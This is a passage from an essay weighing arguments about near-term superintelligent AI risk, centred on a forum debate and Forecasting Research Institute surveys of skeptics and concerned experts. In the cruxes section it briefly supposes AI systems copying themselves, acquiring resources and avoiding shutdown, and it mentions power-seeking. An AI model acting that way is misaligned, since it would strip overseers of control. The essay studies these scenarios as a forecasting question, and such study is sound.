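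Skeptics can distrust the people giving the warning without rejecting any premise. That distrust doesn't make the argument wrong, and Chappell is a philosopher with no AI company to promote. But he defends the 1% figure partly by saying that a fair number of experts take near-term ASI seriously, which won't persuade readers who distrust those experts.

fergusq, for example, thinks that Bengio and his co-authors know their evidence is weak. In his view, they wrote the International AI Safety Report so that nothing in it is technically incorrect, but phrases like "impending risk" make it more alarming than its findings justify. He also looked up some of the papers it cites on loss of control. One, from 2024, argues that making AI systems bigger will probably lead to AGI, because nobody has identified an important ability that doesn't improve with size. fergusq replies that continual learning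 is such an ability.

That is a fair criticism of the paper. But a reader who discovers that a warning relies on a weak paper should usually just return to the estimate she had before reading the warning. fergusq partly answers this by arguing that the experts would have presented better evidence if they had any. Its absence counts slightly against them, but less than it would if they claimed to have proof, since the report openly says that the evidence is limited.

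Yarrow Bouchard has a more personal reason for distrust, alleging that the online community most worried about AGI has produced several cults. If so, we shouldn't treat that community's confidence as evidence, but the allegation doesn't affect test results that other people have collected.

### How the forum discussion ended

Chappell wrote that it would be incredible to deny that the present is among the great periods of progress in computer science. Mathers replied that if Chappell found this incredible to deny and fergusq didn't, it would be very hard to get any further. Mathers thought Chappell was right about the 1%, but he didn't know how to prove it to a skeptic. He could say that AI had improved a lot in a short time and that AGI didn't seem to be more than twenty similar jumps away, but he admitted that he couldn't find enough evidence for the second claim.

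Three days later, Mathers explained that he did have some evidence. He follows the field, has some idea of what AI still can't do, and has seen how fast it has improved. However, it isn't obvious how to weigh this evidence. He could offer it to a stranger who had never heard of AI and asked why the chance wasn't far below 1%, but there wasn't much point in telling fergusq, an AI researcher who probably had most of it already.

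Two sensible people can have the same evidence, talk it over and still disagree. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes Robert Aumann's theorem that rational people can't end up with different probabilities if they started with the same ones and each knows the other's current estimate, knows that the other knows hers, and so on. The theorem doesn't apply when people start with different probabilities, as they often do. Suppose that before looking at recent progress, one person gives ASI a 1 in 100 chance of arriving this decade and another gives it 1 in 10,000. Both then decide that the progress is five times as likely if ASI is near as if it isn't. The first person's estimate rises to about 4.8% and the second's to about 0.05%, so they are still almost a hundred times apart.

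Mathers strongly agreed with fergusq that there probably won't be AGI within ten years. fergusq granted that Ada Lovelace should have allowed a credible chance of rapid progress, and Mathers granted that investors may be mistaken about AI. But neither said he had changed his mind about the 1%.

In the last comment, on 26 January, Bouchard asked Mathers how far his forecast would fall if the AI industry turned out to be a bubble and burst. This is a better question than another request for proof, because if his forecast would hardly change, then the investment was never an important reason for it and they could stop arguing about investors.

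### Who has to prove it?

fergusq thinks that Mathers's difficulty counts against the 1%, because the burden of proof lies on the person making the claim and extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Mathers doesn't think the burden is necessarily on his side. Serious scientists are trying to build AGI and are making some progress. He also doesn't find AGI within a hundred years extraordinary even in the way that Scotland winning the next football World Cup would be.

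A claim is extraordinary here if it had a very low probability before anyone looked at the evidence. Raising a probability from 1 in 10,000 to 1% takes evidence about a hundred times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, while raising it from 1 in 200 to 1% takes evidence only twice as likely. So fergusq's rule is correct, but the strength of the evidence needed depends on the starting probability, and he and Mathers disagree about that probability.

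How much evidence is needed also depends on the claim. Raising a probability from 1 in 10,000 to 50% takes evidence about a hundred times stronger than raising it to 1%. fergusq calls ASI "the most extreme progress imaginable" and wants evidence to match. That would be a sensible standard for believing that ASI will arrive this decade, but it is much too high for believing there is a 1% chance that it will.

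A burden of proof is better understood as a rule about what to do when the evidence is inconclusive. A court acquits a defendant if the prosecution fails to prove its case, even if the jurors think he is probably guilty, because we think it is worse to convict an innocent person than to release a guilty one. fergusq can reasonably expect people who want to fund safety research or restrict his work to make their case first. But he can't use the same rule to show that the chance of ASI is "way less than 1%" per decade, because that is also a claim, and no probability is correct by default.

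### A modest conclusion and larger demands

Chappell asks for investigation and unspecified precautions. He hadn't proposed a ban, but fergusq brings one up in his first reply, arguing that governments can't write narrow rules for a technology nobody understands yet, so the only effective policy would be a blanket ban on AI research. According to fergusq, there would be no way to end the ban, because nobody can study the safety of a technology that doesn't exist.

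Still, skeptics have some reason to think about bans, because others have used the same uncertainty to justify much larger demands. Druzin and colleagues, for example, propose keeping AI products off the market until people fully understand their potential harms. In a related trick, which the philosopher Nicholas Shackel called the "motte and bailey", someone makes an ambitious claim, retreats to an obvious one when challenged, and returns to the ambitious claim once the challenger has gone. Skeptics may fear that if they agree that AI risk "warrants precautionary measures", someone will later quote them in support of a pause.

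That is a good reason to be careful about signing open letters, but it doesn't show that the modest conclusion is false. It is also unfair to accuse Chappell of the trick because of what other people demand. On the illustrative figures given earlier, the risk must be about 3,000 times as high for an industry-wide pause to break even as for research, so someone can consistently support the research and oppose the pause. Defenders could make it easier to accept one without the other by naming a specific measure and its cost whenever they ask for agreement.

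Skeptics can make the opposite mistake by refuting the case for a ban and concluding that there is nothing to investigate. fergusq doesn't quite do this, because he objects to research on separate grounds, but his argument about bans doesn't strengthen that objection.

### Resisting arguments one can't refute

Some people follow the basic argument, can't find a mistake in it, and still don't believe it. Scott Alexander (2013) defended this seemingly irrational habit in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. A friend of his had complained that job applicants lacked the basic skill of accepting a conclusion after hearing a valid argument for it. Alexander agreed at first, but then decided that having this skill would be a terrible idea. He thinks he could out-argue the average uneducated person on almost anything, so that person would be foolish to believe every argument they couldn't refute.

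Alexander had been in that position himself when he read fringe books on ancient history. Each book convinced him, then the rebuttal did, and then the reply to the rebuttal. He concluded that in this field, his finding an argument convincing was very little evidence that it was true.

Suppose that in an unfamiliar field, a person fails to refute 90% of the arguments she hears for true claims and 60% of those for false ones. Failing to refute an argument then multiplies the odds of its conclusion by only 1.5. If she thought the conclusion had a 0.1% chance of being true, her record justifies raising that only to about 0.15%.

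Nearly everyone, including most philosophers, is in this position about ASI. The habit also protects people against Pascal's muggers and anyone else who cites an arbitrary danger to demand money. So a skeptic who can't say what is wrong with Chappell's premises may still be right not to adopt the 1% figure.

But the habit gives her no reason to be very confident that Chappell is wrong, because if she can't judge arguments about AI, she can't judge the arguments that it is safe either. Her low estimate has to come from something she trusts more, such as her general knowledge that most predicted disasters don't happen. She should also treat checkable facts differently from clever reasoning. A person who can't judge whether an AI would seek power may still be able to see whether a testing organization has caught one doing so. Alexander himself trusts his judgment on subjects he has studied,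 including AI.

### What happened when the two sides talked for two months

The Forecasting Research Institute has twice tested whether skeptics just need more time with the arguments. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views during the four-month tournament in 2022. Some readers of the first results, including Alexander, suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments before and had too many other questions to answer.

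The institute therefore brought together a smaller group in April and May 2023 to discuss only AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. The institute chose eleven people, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. The other eleven were mostly AI safety researchers and other people who knew the field, whom the institute expected to put the chance of catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that paid for the study, recommended many of this second group.

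The study calls the first group "skeptics", but "doubters" is a better name, because some of them accept something very close to the basic argument. The typical doubter spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant 31. Participants in both groups read background material, debated on an online forum and met a member of the other group by video every two weeks. During these calls, each had to summarize the other's views. The table shows the median answers.

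| Question | Doubters | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 (before the discussions) | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, after the discussions | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI causes extinction, halves the population or makes people's lives very bad, by 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
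| The same, within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. In a survey at the end, each group's list of the other side's best arguments was similar to the other side's own list, though some participants still felt misunderstood. The small fall in the concerned group's median isn't good evidence of persuasion either. Six of its members lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4, just before the study.

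The groups also agreed that very capable AI will probably exist this century. They disagreed about how soon it would surpass people at everything, how likely it would be to develop goals that involve killing people, how hard it is to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. These skeptics therefore dispute the premise about survival rather than the one about AI's arrival. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) emphasizes that even some skeptics expect a real chance of catastrophe within 1,000 years. That narrows the disagreement about AI but not about urgency, since Chappell's principle covers only near-term risks.

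The skeptics' estimates also depend on what counts as a catastrophe. The study counted only extinction, or a collapse that leaves fewer than a million people or almost no economy for a million years. It would not count people living comfortably under the permanent rule of machines, which Chappell would call disempowerment. When the question covered a wider range of terrible outcomes, the skeptics' estimate for this century was about sixty times as high.

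### Skeptics who accept precaution

When the institute asked for the best arguments on the concerned side, skeptics were much more likely than concerned participants to mention caution about unlikely but extremely dangerous scenarios. One wrote that it was "appropriate to adopt a precautionary approach". Another said that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". These skeptics understood the basic argument and thought well of it, but their estimates hardly changed. That makes sense, because a reason to take precautions against an unlikely disaster isn't a reason to think it more likely.

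The study measured what people thought would happen, not which precautions they supported, so it doesn't show how often the basic argument fails. Someone whose estimate of the risk stays at 0.12% for two months can still want governments to investigate. If a life is valued at $10 million, removing a 0.12% risk of death is worth $12,000 per person.

One skeptic thought the policy response should be the same whether the chance of losing 60% of humanity is 1% or 25%, because both are too high. That is true of cheap research, which would be worthwhile in either case, but not of a long pause, which might be worthwhile at 25% and not at 1%.

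### What would change their minds

Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change people's estimates for 2100. They and the participants came up with about 250. The one that would most reduce the disagreement between the groups was whether METR or a similar organization would conclude, by the end of 2030, that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory.

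If that happened, the median doubter's estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1%. But the median doubter gave it only a 1% chance of happening, while the median concerned participant gave it 25%. Learning the answer would, on average, reduce the gap between a typical doubter and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Most of that reduction would come from concerned participants lowering their estimates if the tests found nothing.

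The rules of probability require something like this small change, though it may look like stubbornness. A person's present estimate has to equal the average of the estimates she might hold later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. If her estimate is 0.1% now, she can't think there is more than a 10% chance that it will be 1% by 2030. Her estimate is low partly because she expects not to see alarming evidence. She could still be badly wrong, and if such evidence appears, she should change her mind quickly.

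The groups also trusted different kinds of reasoning. The doubters started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. They gave little weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, but said they would respond to demonstrations of dangerous behaviour. The concerned participants started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived, and were more willing to follow a chain of reasoning. A defender who offers the doubters a tidier set of premises is therefore still offering a kind of argument they distrust.

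Karger and colleagues also suspect bias. They argue that people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when no result will prove them wrong within their lifetimes. In the tournament, people who were very worried about AI made unusually extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and they overestimated how worried other people were. These results suggest bias, but someone who honestly believes that AI will be safe until it suddenly becomes dangerous would make the same pattern of forecasts. The same bias could also affect skeptics, since their forecasts for 2100 can't be checked any sooner.

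In other fields, scholars who work with their opponents don't often convert each other either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* found that about 34% of these scholars reported a change in beliefs, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated. Many had at least run a study together and could say when each theory held. People who disagree about the year 2100 can't test their views with an experiment. The institute also had only 22 participants and chose them because they disagreed strongly, so they may have been harder to persuade than most people.

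### Where skeptics should move

The basic argument may be sound even though it fails to persuade skeptics, since a person can reject an argument because she doubts a premise that is true. Her rejection counts against the argument only if she has a good reason for it.

Chappell never said that ASI would probably arrive soon, so someone whose only objection is that it probably won't should accept his call for investigation. Someone whose skepticism relied on slow progress should also reconsider. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and the experts expected it in 2030, but systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. This is a good reason to expect powerful AI earlier, but a much weaker reason to expect it to kill people.

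Extremely low estimates are hard to defend too. One doubter began the 2023 study by putting the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at one in a billion. On the figures given earlier, an asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs is hundreds of times more likely than that to hit the Earth in the same period. Nobody understands future AI well enough to be so sure. (By the end of the study, the lowest estimate in the group was one in a million.)

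Skeptics who call safety research useless should say whether they mean it removes none of the risk or only a little, because even a small reduction could justify the cost of a small programme. Like Mathers, they can support some public spending without donating themselves.

Skeptics don't have to accept the 1% estimate just because they can't disprove it, and they don't have to trust AI companies or support a pause. fergusq can stay below 1% if he has technical reasons to be sure enough that present methods won't get close to ASI. But he should say which results would count against his view. He has partly done so by naming continual learning as the most important thing current systems lack. If someone builds a system that does this well, he should raise his estimate a great deal.
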